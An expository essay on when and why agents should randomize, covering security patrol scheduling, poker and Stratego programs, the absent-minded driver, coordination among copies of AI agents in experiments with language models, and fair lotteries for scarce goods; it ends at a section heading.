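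ARMOR treats the police as the leader. Attackers know the odds of a checkpoint on each road but not where the checkpoints will be that day. They come in several types, from petty criminals to well-financed terrorists, each with its own payoffs and probability. The program looks for the mix of checkpoint placements that gives the police the highest expected reward, given that every type then chooses its best target or stays away. In one example, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, and an attack by road C would do little damage. A likely solution covers A and B together 70 percent of the time and each of the other two pairs 15 percent, so roads A and B each have a checkpoint on 85 percent of days and road C on 30 percent.

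It is hard to tell how much the weighting helped. Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR with a scheduler that gave every terminal equal odds. On one Friday, three dog units placed by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six placed uniformly scored −1.47. But the scores come from the same model of attackers that ARMOR optimizes against, so ARMOR was bound to score higher. The police reported several arrests at its checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car, but gave no figure for what the old routine would have caught.

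Officers can force or forbid a particular checkpoint, for example when they have a tip-off. If they did this often, their own habits would replace the calculated odds, so the program warns them when an override goes strongly against those odds. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) mentions a similar later system at the US Coast Guard, and *Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites others for ticket inspections on public transit and for wildlife protection.

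### Bluffing and hidden information

In poker, the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs. Bluffing makes money when opponents expect few bluffs and fold, but loses money when they expect many and match the bet. A good player therefore has to judge how often to bluff as well as when.

Zollman recounts how the professional poker player Annie Duke randomized her play against Erik Seidel, who knew her game well and adapted faster than she did whenever she changed her style. She stopped trying to outguess him, adopted a strategy that minimized her maximum loss, and won. This would not have worked if Seidel had been able to read her face, because a mannerism that revealed a bluff would have revealed what she had randomly chosen to do.

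Computer programs took the same approach much further. DeepStack reached expert level at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and in 2018 the makers of Libratus reported that it had beaten top professionals. A program for games with more players followed in 2019. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain that these successes did not spread to every game because the most successful methods needed more computation as the amount of hidden information grew. A hold'em player can have 1,326 possible hands. In the board game Stratego, each player can arrange their 40 pieces, whose identities the opponent cannot see, in more than 10³³ ways.

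Their program, Ataraxos, learns Stratego by playing against itself and increasing the probability of choices that led to wins. A naive version of this training tends to cycle between strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who drifts towards rock teaches its opponent to play paper, which makes scissors attractive, and so on. Ataraxos damps the cycles by penalizing extreme strategies heavily at first, then reducing both the penalty and the size of its updates. During a game, it guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out possible continuations and adjusts its move probabilities before choosing. It draws its opening arrangement at random from a learned distribution.

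In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. The researchers chose a long series partly because strong Stratego play requires a lot of randomization, which makes luck matter more than in chess. They also wanted to give Niemeijer a chance to find a weakness. He had three weeks, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him.

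The result is good evidence that a top human could not find a usable pattern in 20 games. It does not put a limit on the program's exploitability, which is how much more an opponent who knew its whole policy could win against it than against the best possible policy. Estimating exploitability requires a deliberate search for the opponent's best reply.

Programs have recently reached superhuman play in other games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players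 189–67 and 32–18. These scores measure overall skill, and good randomization is only one part of that skill.

### Death in Damascus

Philosophers discuss a more extreme version of the opponent who anticipates every move. A traveler must go to Aleppo or Damascus. An oracle predicts which city she will choose and sends Death to meet her there. If the oracle is never wrong, she dies whichever city she chooses.

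Now suppose she chooses her city by tossing a fair coin, and the oracle can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. Death has to guess where she will go, as Bob does in matching pennies, and her chance of survival rises from 0 to one half. If the coin is biased and sends her to Aleppo with probability p, Death waits in the likelier city and she survives with probability min(p, 1 − p), so a fair coin is best.

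If the oracle can also foresee the toss, the coin is useless. If it foresees the toss with probability f and otherwise has to guess, she survives with probability (1 − f)/2. Zollman also asks what happens after the coin has landed. If the oracle can still read her mind as she sets out for Aleppo, she will want to toss another coin. As with the cookies, her own uncertainty doesn't help her, and a definite decision to go to Aleppo would work just as well if the oracle couldn't predict it.

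A predictor might also punish people for randomizing. If survival is worth 1 and tossing a coin carries a penalty of c, the toss is worth 1/2 − c, so the agent should toss only if c is below one half. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expects the player to leave the open one. The problem often includes a harsher penalty for randomizing, in which the predictor leaves the closed box empty for anyone it expects to randomize. A player who tosses a fair coin then gets $500 on average, while one who reliably takes only the closed box gets $1 million.

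Even in the Damascus case, tossing the coin is better as a policy but no better as an act at the last moment. Suppose the traveler is about to toss it, and the oracle has foreseen this and already sent Death to one of the cities. She has no idea which. Walking straight to Aleppo would also give her an even chance, so at that point she has no reason to prefer the toss. But if she were the kind of person who skips the toss and walks to Aleppo, the oracle would have foreseen that and sent Death there. Icard notes that philosophers on both sides of the dispute over causal decision theory, which judges acts only by what they cause, have defended randomizing here.

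No human predictor comes close to this oracle, but someone with a copy of an AI agent, its prompt and its seed might come close by running the copy in advance. To be safe from such a predictor, the agent needs a randomizer whose output the predictor cannot reproduce.

### When the equilibrium mix is the wrong target

If Bob is tossing a fair coin, Ann breaks even whatever she does, so the equilibrium gives her no positive reason to play her part in it. She sticks to it because Bob might notice and exploit any deviation.

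Learning programs run into the same difficulty. The textbook chapter *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* follows two of them through repeated penalty kicks. In equilibrium, the goalkeeper jumps right 30 percent of the time and the kicker shoots right 40 percent of the time. One run ended close to these rates, at 33.8 and 39.9 percent, but such programs tend not to settle there. When one player reaches its equilibrium strategy, the other loses nothing by drifting away from its own. The first player then changes its strategy to take advantage, and the cycle begins again.

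Ann's guaranteed minimum winnings also disappear once the game is no longer zero-sum. In the auditor's game, the equilibrium rate of 10 percent is unsafe because the auditor loses 0.92 units per claim if claimants pad everything anyway, out of spite or ignorance. Her safest policy is to check every claim, which caps the loss at 0.2. But if claimants would believe an announced rate just above 10 percent and respond sensibly, checking every claim costs ten times as much as checking at that rate. An agent that always prepared for the worst case would then waste its principal's money and subject every honest claimant to a check.

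Even in a zero-sum game, a player who uses the safe mix against a weak opponent, such as the earlier player who favored rock, wins less than she could. If Bob shows heads 70 percent of the time, Ann can win an average of 0.4 units per round by always showing heads, whereas flipping a fair coin wins her nothing on average.

Bob may be setting a trap. According to the same textbook chapter, an opponent can play badly on purpose to train a learner into a bad strategy, and then switch. Its example is a player who tallies the opponent's past choices and plays the best reply to them. An opponent who knows this can predict almost every move and nearly always win.

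If Bob has set a trap, always showing heads loses Ann 1 unit per round. Exploiting him is worthwhile on average as long as she thinks the chance of a trap is below 0.4/1.4, or about 29 percent. Leaning only slightly towards heads shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss by the same factor, so the threshold stays the same. Leaning slightly makes sense only if she wants to limit how much she can lose. Because Ataraxos never adapted to Niemeijer, he could not bait it, though it may also have missed some easy points.

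## Randomizing when copies or forgotten moments must act differently

An agent may need to randomize even when nobody is trying to outguess it. If two situations look the same to the agent but call for different actions, a deterministic policy gets at least one of them wrong. This can happen to a single agent that forgets what it has already done, or to many identical agents that receive the same information at once. If the agent randomizes independently each time, it has a chance of getting every case right.

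### The absent-minded driver

Zollman describes a philosophy professor who drives past two identical barns on her way home. Turning after the second barn gets her home quickly, which is worth 3. Turning after the first leaves her hopelessly lost, which is worth 0. If she passes both, she gets lost but soon notices, which is worth 1. She is so deep in thought that at either barn, she cannot tell whether she has already passed the other.

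If she turns whenever she sees a barn, she gets 0, and if she never turns, she gets 1. Neither policy can get her home quickly, because that requires going straight at one barn and turning at the other. If she instead turns with probability p at each barn, her expected utility is

V(p) = 0 × p + 3 × (1 − p)p + 1 × (1 − p)² = 1 + p − 2p².

This is highest when p is 1/4, which gives 9/8. She now gets home quickly on 3 trips in 16, which more than makes up for the quarter of trips on which she turns too early.

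She has to flip a new coin at each barn. If she flipped one in her office to choose between "always turn" and "never turn", she would do the same thing at both barns and average less than 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the problem, with slightly different payoffs, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. They also proved, following earlier work by Isbell, that without an opponent, randomizing can beat every deterministic policy only if the agent may face the same-looking decision more than once in a single run. Other kinds of forgetting do not justify randomizing. For example, a driver who hears a traffic report, forgets it and then chooses a route makes that choice only once. She could flip any coins before she sets out and follow the resulting plan, so by the averaging argument, randomizing cannot beat her best deterministic plan.

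### Changing the plan at the barn

The professor's plan raises a puzzle once she reaches a barn. If she follows it on many trips, she reaches the first barn every time and the second three-quarters of the time. Out of every seven barns she reaches, four are first barns and three are second barns, so she should think she has a 3/7 chance of being at the second. Turning now is therefore worth 3/7 × 3 = 9/7. Zollman concludes that she will want to abandon the plan, because turning is worth more than keeping to it.

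However, the plan is also worth 9/7 at this point. It is worth 9/8 if she is at the first barn and 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/2 if she is at the second, and

4/7 × 9/8 + 3/7 × 3/2 = 9/7.

Going straight is worth the same, so she has no reason to depart from the plan now as long as she expects to follow it at any later barn.

She does have a reason if she expects a change of mind at one barn to carry over to the other. With a 4/7 chance of being at the first barn, the best probability of turning to adopt for both is 5/8. But a driver who always turned with probability 5/8 would average only 0.84 per trip, which is worse than never turning. If she then kept correcting her beliefs to fit each new rule and reconsidering, she would end up turning half the time. She would then average exactly 1 per trip, losing everything she had gained by using the coin.

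Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox, because a driver at one intersection can decide only what to do there and has to take her behavior at the other as given. Piccione and Rubinstein replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that this is a strange belief, since she will face the same circumstances at the other intersection and presumably reason the same way. They think the puzzle is sharpest for a driver who can't randomize. If she plans never to turn, she is equally likely to be at either intersection when she reaches one, so turning is worth 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for going straight. But if she is the kind of driver who turns, she would have turned at the first intersection, so this must be the first and turning is worth 0.

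Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that decision theory can settle which view is right. The dispute matters less in practice than it might seem, because the four main replies they review all support the original plan, though for different reasons. An engineer who programs a forgetful robot can avoid the question by choosing one rule for every barn. She uses the calculation in the office to find the rule that earns the most.

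### Too little memory

Few agents are as forgetful as the professor, but all have finite memories. Icard shows that a finite memory is enough to make randomizing useful, even for an agent that reasons perfectly.

In his example, an agent watches coin flips and has to guess which of two coins it is seeing. One lands heads 99 percent of the time and the other 90 percent, and both are equally likely to be the one flipped. The agent can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic policy is to guess the 99 percent coin until the first tails, then guess the other coin forever. This guess is right about 68 percent of the time after 100 flips, but barely better than chance by 500 flips, because even the 99 percent coin eventually lands tails.

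The agent aims to return to its first guess after a long run of heads, but it cannot count them, so the first heads after a tails looks the same to it as the fiftieth. It can instead switch back with a probability of about 3 percent each time it sees heads, so that it switches after about 30 heads on average. With this rule it is right about 77 percent of the time, however long it watches.

In another of Icard's examples, a restaurant owner wants to know how many different people ate there in a year but cannot keep a list. With so little memory, no deterministic method comes close to the right answer for every possible sequence of customers, but a randomized method can. For instance, she could use a randomly chosen formula that turns each name into a number between 0 and 1, and remember only the smallest number so far. Repeat visits do not change that number, and the more distinct customers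 there are, the smaller it tends to be.

Randomizing can still be a poor substitute for memory. *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* gives an example that amounts to a robot moving between two identical-looking rooms. In one room it should take the left door, and in the other the right door. The correct door earns 1 point and leads to the other room, while the wrong one loses 1 point and leaves the robot where it is. The robot does not see its score. If it always picks the same door, it soon gets stuck and loses a point every turn. If it picks at random, it breaks even on average, which is the best it can do without memory. If it can remember which door it tried last, it can alternate between left and right, making at most one mistake and earning a point on all the other turns.

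Piccione and Rubinstein explicitly assume that their driver cannot use an outside aid to keep track of where she is. A software agent usually can, for example by writing to a log, and it should consider doing so before randomizing.

### Exactly one volunteer

Piccione and Rubinstein mention another reading of the driver's problem, also due to Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organization. Its members have the same interests and follow the same simple instructions at different places or times. Copies of an AI agent fit this description well.

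Suppose a server crashes and n copies of a maintenance agent notice at the same moment. Exactly one of them should restart it, because the server stays down if none does and they interrupt each other if several do. The copies see the same thing and cannot communicate. If they share a deterministic policy, either all of them restart the server or none does, so the policy always fails when there are two or more copies.

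If each copy acts with probability p, the chance that exactly one acts is

n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The chance of success is highest when p = 1/n, so that one copy acts on average. It is then 50 percent with two copies and 39 percent with ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37 percent, as the number of copies grows. With many copies, there is also about a 37 percent chance that none acts and about a 26 percent chance that two or more do.

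If a failed attempt does no harm and the copies can see that it failed, they can try again, and they will need fewer than three attempts on average. If a server that stays down is much worse than an interrupted restart, each copy should act with a higher probability. At p = 3/n, the chance that nobody acts falls to about 5 percent. If duplicates do no harm, as when several people report the same fire, every copy should act without randomizing.

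### A bar, a drought and a shared resource

The crowded bar described earlier is the best-known problem of this kind in which there is room for more than one agent. Economists call it the El Farol problem, after a bar in Santa Fe. A forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded.

The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart applied similar reasoning to moral rules. Suppose a town in a drought can spare water for a few gardens but not for all of them. The reservoir runs dry if all the residents reason that one more garden makes no difference, but the spare water is wasted if they all follow a rule against watering. Smart proposed that people who know they all reason alike should each take a small chance of breaking the rule.

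That chance should often be smaller than a fair share of the capacity. If 1,000 households share enough water for 20 gardens and each waters its garden with a 2 percent chance, they will water 20 gardens on average but exceed the limit about 44 percent of the time. With a 1 percent chance, they will leave half the water unused on average but exceed the limit less than 0.2 percent of the time. The best chance depends on how much worse it is to run out than to leave water unused.

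Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested language models on a small version of the problem. In each round, every agent decided whether to request one unit of a limited resource, after seeing how many had requested it in recent rounds. With four agents and two units, the larger models requested more than was available in 72.5 percent of rounds, and the smaller ones in 53.8 percent. If each agent had decided by flipping a fair coin, this would have happened in 31.25 percent of rounds.

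The comparison with coins is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the payoffs encouraged them to make requests. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was enough to go round, or for holding back when the others had overloaded the system, and lost a point otherwise. If four agents randomized perfectly but each tried to maximize its own score, they would request about 65 percent of the time in equilibrium and overload the system in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it at close to that rate, so their overloads are not evidence that they failed to randomize. Only the larger models overloaded it clearly more often.

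Mori and Johnson also caution that they varied several settings at once, so model size may not explain the gap between the two groups. The agents' instructions certainly affected the results. In a version with three agents and one unit, agents given an "optimist" personality overloaded the system in 89 percent of rounds, compared with 25 percent for cautious agents.

### Fifty drivers and two roads

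A larger experiment shows how a single sentence can align the choices of many copies. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini commute on two identical roads for 60 rounds. If n of N drivers take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. When a share s of the drivers takes the first road, the average trip therefore takes

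60 + 160(s − ½)² minutes.

An even split gives 60 minutes. If each of N drivers flips a fair coin, the split is usually slightly uneven, which adds 40/N minutes on average. With 50 drivers, the average is 60.8 minutes.

Each copy saw its own roads and travel times for the past five days, and the prompt asked it to consider how others might react to the same information. Ezaki and colleagues ran ten groups under each of four conditions:

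| What the drivers heard each day | Typical average trip |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many others might follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a report, nearly all the copies changed roads every morning. In one group, a random split of 21 to 29 became 29 to 21 in the next round. All 29 drivers on the slower road then switched, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, putting 48 drivers on the same road. From then on, the crowd moved back and forth between the roads.

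With the warning, about 96 percent of the drivers stayed on the same road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. In a typical split of 47 to 3, a driver on the crowded road took 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by switching while the others stayed. Very few switched, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

The crowding was therefore not a Nash equilibrium. But if the drivers had all followed the same deterministic rule, "switch to the empty road", the whole crowd would have moved there. They needed to split about evenly between the roads, which they could do by randomizing or by being different from one another.

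People managed it because their habits differed. In twelve groups of 20 people, trips averaged about 62 minutes, with or without the tip and warning, which is what a group of that size would average if everyone chose a road by flipping a fair coin. But people weren't choosing that way. Some nearly always took the road that had been less crowded and others nearly always avoided it, and their habits in the first half of the game strongly predicted those in the second. The habits roughly canceled out, like those of the people who always go to the bar and the people who never do.

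When people shared the roads with copies, they learned to take the road that the copies avoided. In groups of 5 people and 15 copies, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the copies' trips averaged 80. If the copies had been driving for real users, those users would have had longer trips because their agents were so similar.

Ezaki and colleagues also spread the drivers out by giving them different information. In groups of 20 copies, the average trip took 71 minutes when all of them saw only yesterday's travel times and 95 minutes when all of them got the tip and warning. When 5 got the tip and warning and the other 15 saw the travel times, the average fell to 65 minutes.

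Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 made almost no difference, and the warning still added about 28 minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the emptier road more often after the warning, but it added only 3 to 5 minutes to their trips. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing cut the average under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But more reasoning did not help every model. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. All the prompts asked the models to think about other drivers, which may have encouraged the second-guessing that made trips longer.

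### Asking models to differ

The two-road game does not show whether copies can act differently when that is their explicit goal. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* with 16 language models and 301 people. Algorithmic monoculture means that the same or closely similar systems make many decisions, as when many employers screen applicants with one model. The researchers made 12 open-ended requests, such as to name a city or a color. One group of people could give any valid answer, another earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, and a third for differing from one. The models faced the same three tasks but received only a description of the reward.

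The table shows how often two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer.

| Task | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models understood the task, since they agreed much less often when they were supposed to differ. In their written reasoning, they often argued for an obscure answer, but this fails if every copy thinks of the same one. If they had picked uniformly at random from the 26 letters of the alphabet, two copies would have named the same letter only 4 percent of the time.

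Comparing copies with people is somewhat unfair, because no two people are copies of each other. Pairs of different models are a fairer comparison, and their result was much closer to the human figure. Results also varied widely between models. When they were supposed to differ, copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 percent of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11 percent. Ballestero and colleagues collected the answers in November 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

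Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its reasoning but had little effect on the results. Having the model write a long list of valid answers and then choose one at random helped more. Raising the temperature also reduced agreement, but even at extreme settings the models were worse than people at giving different answers. Raising it also made them worse at giving matching answers.

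An agent that shares a task with its copies therefore has to recognize whether they need to act alike or differently. If they need to meet somewhere, their similarity helps and randomizing gets in the way. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that models often match or outperform people at picking the same option without communicating, though they do worse when the obvious choice depends on subtle cultural knowledge.

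### Roles, names and messages

Copies that need to act differently don't need to randomize if something already distinguishes them. If the maintenance agents were numbered, the rule "copy 1 restarts the server" would succeed every time, while independent coin flips succeed 37 percent of the time. On the two roads, sending odd-numbered drivers one way and even-numbered drivers the other would cut the average trip from 60.8 minutes to 60.

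Numbering helps much more when the exact number matters, because independent coin flips alone are unreliable there. When only a rough split is needed, coin flips do almost as well as assigned roles, and the gap shrinks as the group grows.

Assigned roles have weaknesses too. Someone has to assign them and update them as copies start and stop. If copy 1 is responsible for restarting the server but is down, nobody will restart it unless the other copies can tell that copy 1 is down. Each copy also needs a different label, because copies that base their choices on the same task number will still choose alike.

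Communication alone does not solve the problem, because identical agents in identical situations send identical messages. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that identical, nameless processors cannot always break this symmetry deterministically. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) extends this work to teams of learning agents and studies a game in which n identical agents choose among n actions and succeed only if all their choices are different. If each agent chooses uniformly and independently, they succeed with probability n!/nⁿ, which is 50 percent for two agents, 22 percent for three and 4 percent for five.

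Agents that can broadcast random numbers do much better. Each draws and announces a number, and they all apply the same rule, such as "the highest number takes the first action, the next highest takes the second". Patil and colleagues prove that if each agent shares k random bits, the best possible chance of success equals the chance that all the agents' numbers are different. For two agents this is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so ten bits each are enough to succeed 99.9 percent of the time.

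In a neural network built on this idea, every agent draws a new random number at each step and ignores teammates with lower numbers. The agent with the highest number ignores all its teammates, and the others can adjust to those ranked above them. After training, teams of two and three succeeded every time, while most standard methods did no better than independent random choice. Adding random noise inside the network without the ranking did not help.

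Having the agents act one after another in a fixed order also succeeded every time in this game, but someone had to set the order, and each extra agent made the method slower. Training with the random ranking failed when there were five agents, probably because they so rarely succeeded by chance that they had little to learn from. In a simulated food-gathering task, removing the ranking made almost no difference, because the agents stood in different places and so already had different information.

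Copies that can remember and share a number may need to randomize only once. If a thousand copies each draw a random 64-bit number when they start, the chance that any two match is about 3 in 100 trillion. Whenever the server crashes, the copy with the lowest number can restart it. However, this gives the same copy the job every time, so if the job is a burden, it always falls on the same user. Drawing new numbers for each job would share the burden more evenly.

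## Randomizing to share out scarce goods fairly

A lottery can share out benefits as well as burdens, even indivisible ones. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Maria and Omar, with the same need, waiting time and prospects. Most people would want the hospital to draw lots. The averaging argument gives the hospital no reason to do so, since the kidney would do the same amount of good for either patient.

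In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used this as an objection to John Harsanyi, who had derived utilitarianism from a few axioms, one of which requires society to rank its options by expected utility. As Piller recounts in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Diamond thought this requirement clashed with what people feel about justice, since the coin toss is better than either direct choice because it is fair.

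Suppose a patient's utility is 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, and Maria gets it with probability p. The patients' expected utilities are then p and 1 − p, which add up to 1 whatever p is. Someone who cares about fairness might multiply them instead. The product p(1 − p) is 0 if either patient is certain to get the kidney and highest, at 1/4, with a fair coin. But if she multiplies the patients' *final* utilities and then averages over the two outcomes, she gets 0 for every p, because one patient always ends up with 0. Anyone who strictly prefers the coin must therefore care about something besides who ends up with the kidney.

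Economists distinguish *ex ante* fairness, which concerns people's chances before the draw, from *ex post* fairness, which concerns the results. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, changed Harsanyi's axioms to allow for *ex ante* fairness. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, defended the *ex post* approach against Diamond, but also looked for ways to take account of people's chances within it.

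### What claimants are owed

In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), the philosopher John Broome argued that utilitarianism cannot adequately settle when fairness requires random selection. His own explanation of why the chances matter starts from claims. A person has a claim to a good if somebody owes it to her in particular; being able to use it is not enough. In Piller's example, a cook who needs an onion may have a claim on a neighbor she has helped in the past, but not on everyone who owns onions.

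Broome holds that fairness requires people to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal treatment. If Maria and Omar have equal claims to one kidney, the only perfectly fair result is that neither gets it, which would be a terrible waste. The next fairest option is a lottery, which gives them equal chances, though only one gets the kidney. The hospital should hold one because saving a life matters more than the remaining unfairness.

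As Piller reads Broome, giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally, whether or not a chance is worth anything in itself. Piller thinks some critics misread Broome when they take him to mean that a chance of a kidney is a kind of substitute for a kidney, and object that the loser gets nothing.

Being owed a chance is a reason to hold a lottery, but other reasons can override it. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome asks how to choose between saving one person and saving five. He concludes that tossing a coin is the only fair method, but that you should save the five without tossing it, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

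When claims are unequal, Broome recommends a weighted lottery, which gives stronger claims better odds. Suppose two equally hungry people should each have a 50 percent chance of the only meal. Broome finds it implausible that one of them should have no chance if that person were very slightly less hungry.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to weighted lotteries with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. Hooker sees no reason to take even a 1 in 1,000 chance that she loses. Piller agrees about such cases but not about close ones. Suppose two people have finished a task early and one of them may go home. If one did far more of the work, she should be the one to go. If she did only slightly more, a weighted lottery seems fair. Piller argues that Broome's theory can allow for both judgments, because a lottery creates a serious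 unfairness of its own when someone with a very weak claim wins.

### Why the parent may not flip again

A parent has one concert ticket and two children with equal claims to it. She tosses a coin and the older child wins. But she preferred tossing the coin to giving the older child the ticket, so she seems to have a reason to toss it again. This is Zollman's problem of regret after the draw. If she follows this reasoning every time, she will never hand over the ticket. If she tosses once more only when the older child wins the first toss, the younger child's chance rises to 75 percent, and the procedure is no longer fair.

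She can avoid this by taking the past into account. Handing over the ticket after the toss is different from handing it over without one, because both children have had an equal chance. The value of handing it over depends on how she chose the child, which violates the averaging argument's assumption that payoffs depend only on the act taken. A second toss would make sense if the first was rigged, or if she learned that the older child already had a ticket, so that the children's claims were different from what she thought.

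People often redivide chances after a draw, as Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) found in *When Fair Isn't Fair*. In their experiment, one of twenty lottery tickets would win a prize. Household A already held the ten red tickets, and the participant divided the ten blue ones between households A and B. Most gave all ten to B, which made the chances equal. But on learning that the winning ticket was blue, most wanted to split the blue tickets evenly. Someone who makes both choices gives A a 75 percent chance from the start, 50 percent from the red tickets and 25 percent from half of the blue ones.

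If switching was a lapse that participants regretted, they should have wanted to rule it out in advance. About 40 percent preferred to commit, and about 30 percent preferred to stay flexible. However, the people most prone to switching were overrepresented among those who preferred flexibility, and many of those who chose to commit may only have wanted to avoid answering twice. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people most often follow a simple rule of equalizing whatever chances remain at each stage.

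An agent that hands out goods for other people therefore needs to decide beforehand which draw counts and keep a record of it. Otherwise, whoever can ask for another draw can skew the odds. Some disagreement remains about lotteries that extend over time. The philosopher Gerard Vong argues that Broome's account is unfair in such cases, and Le Blevennec (2023) replies to him in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*.

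### Lotteries near the cut

Organizations that use machine learning to share out jobs, benefits or medical care usually score everyone and accept the top scorers. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that this is often unfair. They draw on Broome's account of claims and on the uncertainty of the scores, which means that an organization with a fixed cutoff will repeat the same mistakes about the same people.

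Their basic proposal is a weighted lottery. If person i has a claim of strength cᵢ, the chance of being drawn first is

wᵢ = cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ.

If four applicants have claims of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their chances of winning are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. If there is a second place to fill, the organization removes the winner and repeats the draw with the other three.

A weighted lottery can waste a lot of information about need or merit. Suppose two patients will die without a kidney, and each one's claim is as strong as their chance of surviving with it. If those chances are 51 and 49 percent, the lottery saves a life 50 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent if the hospital picks the likelier survivor. If they are 75 and 25 percent, it saves a life 62.5 percent of the time instead of 75. At 99 and 1 percent, the average loss is only about one percentage point, but one draw in a hundred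 gives the kidney to someone who will almost certainly die anyway, which is the kind of result Hooker had in mind.

Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which leaves very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. With 200 applicants for 50 places, an organization could accept the top 25 directly, hold a weighted lottery among the next 50 for the other 25 places, and turn down the rest. In one simulation, a partial lottery lowered the expected benefit by 2 percent. With more than two decision-makers, it also cut the share of people whom all of them refused by over 20 percent.

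They tested the idea on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, aiming to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Even without a lottery, only about 63 percent of the people in the top quarter of scores were out of work that long, compared with 44 percent of everyone. A partial lottery for half the places lowered the 63 percent by just 0.8 points.

Another version uses disagreement between models. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different halves of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter. They filled the remaining places by a lottery that weighted each person by the share of models that put them in the top quarter. With one type of model, this randomized about a third of the places among 15 percent of the people and lost 0.2 points, while randomizing the same amounts around the cutoff lost 0.6. They also tried an equal lottery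 among people who were unlike most others in the data. It affected only about 2 percent of the places and lost slightly more than randomizing near the cutoff.

Uncertainty alone does not justify any of these lotteries. If a score is noisy but better than nothing, the person with the highest score is still the best bet, just as the better drug was for the doctor. Noise does reduce the expected benefit lost by holding a lottery, because ignoring a noisy score discards little information. But a lottery still needs another reason, such as Broome's claims or a concern that the same people will bear every mistake. Someone who rejects both can accept all the Swiss results and still choose the top quarter.

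Jain and colleagues do not favor lotteries for every decision. A criminal court, for example, has to judge each defendant on the evidence, and it does not have to compare defendants with one another because acquittals are not scarce. The researchers also do not think that inconsistent human judges are a good substitute for a lottery, because the judges' biases can concentrate bad results on the same groups.

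### One scorer and ten employers

The concern about repeated mistakes is greatest when many organizations use the same system. Suppose ten employers score applicants with one program, and each has one interview slot left for the same five borderline applicants. If they all follow the ranking, the top one of the five gets ten interviews and the other four get none. If each employer instead draws one of the five at random, every applicant has a 20 percent chance at each employer and a

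0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

chance of being refused by all ten. On average, about half an applicant out of the five misses out completely, instead of four. The draws have to be independent, as with copies of a model, because a single draw shared by all ten employers would again leave four of the five with nothing.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with shared parts tend to fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share they would expect if the failures were unrelated. For example, suppose two systems each misjudge 20 percent of people. If their errors were unrelated, both would misjudge 4 percent of people. If both actually misjudge 12 percent, the ratio is 3.

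In tests on credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally had higher ratios than models trained on separate samples from the same source, though both made about the same number of errors. The overlap was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

Sharing a large pretrained model had less consistent effects. For tasks such as spotting earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities, systems built on a shared model overlapped less in their errors than systems trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues expected. On language tasks, errors overlapped most when developers trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged shared model. These were prediction errors on research datasets with models from 2022, so they are only indirect evidence about who gets hired.

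### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

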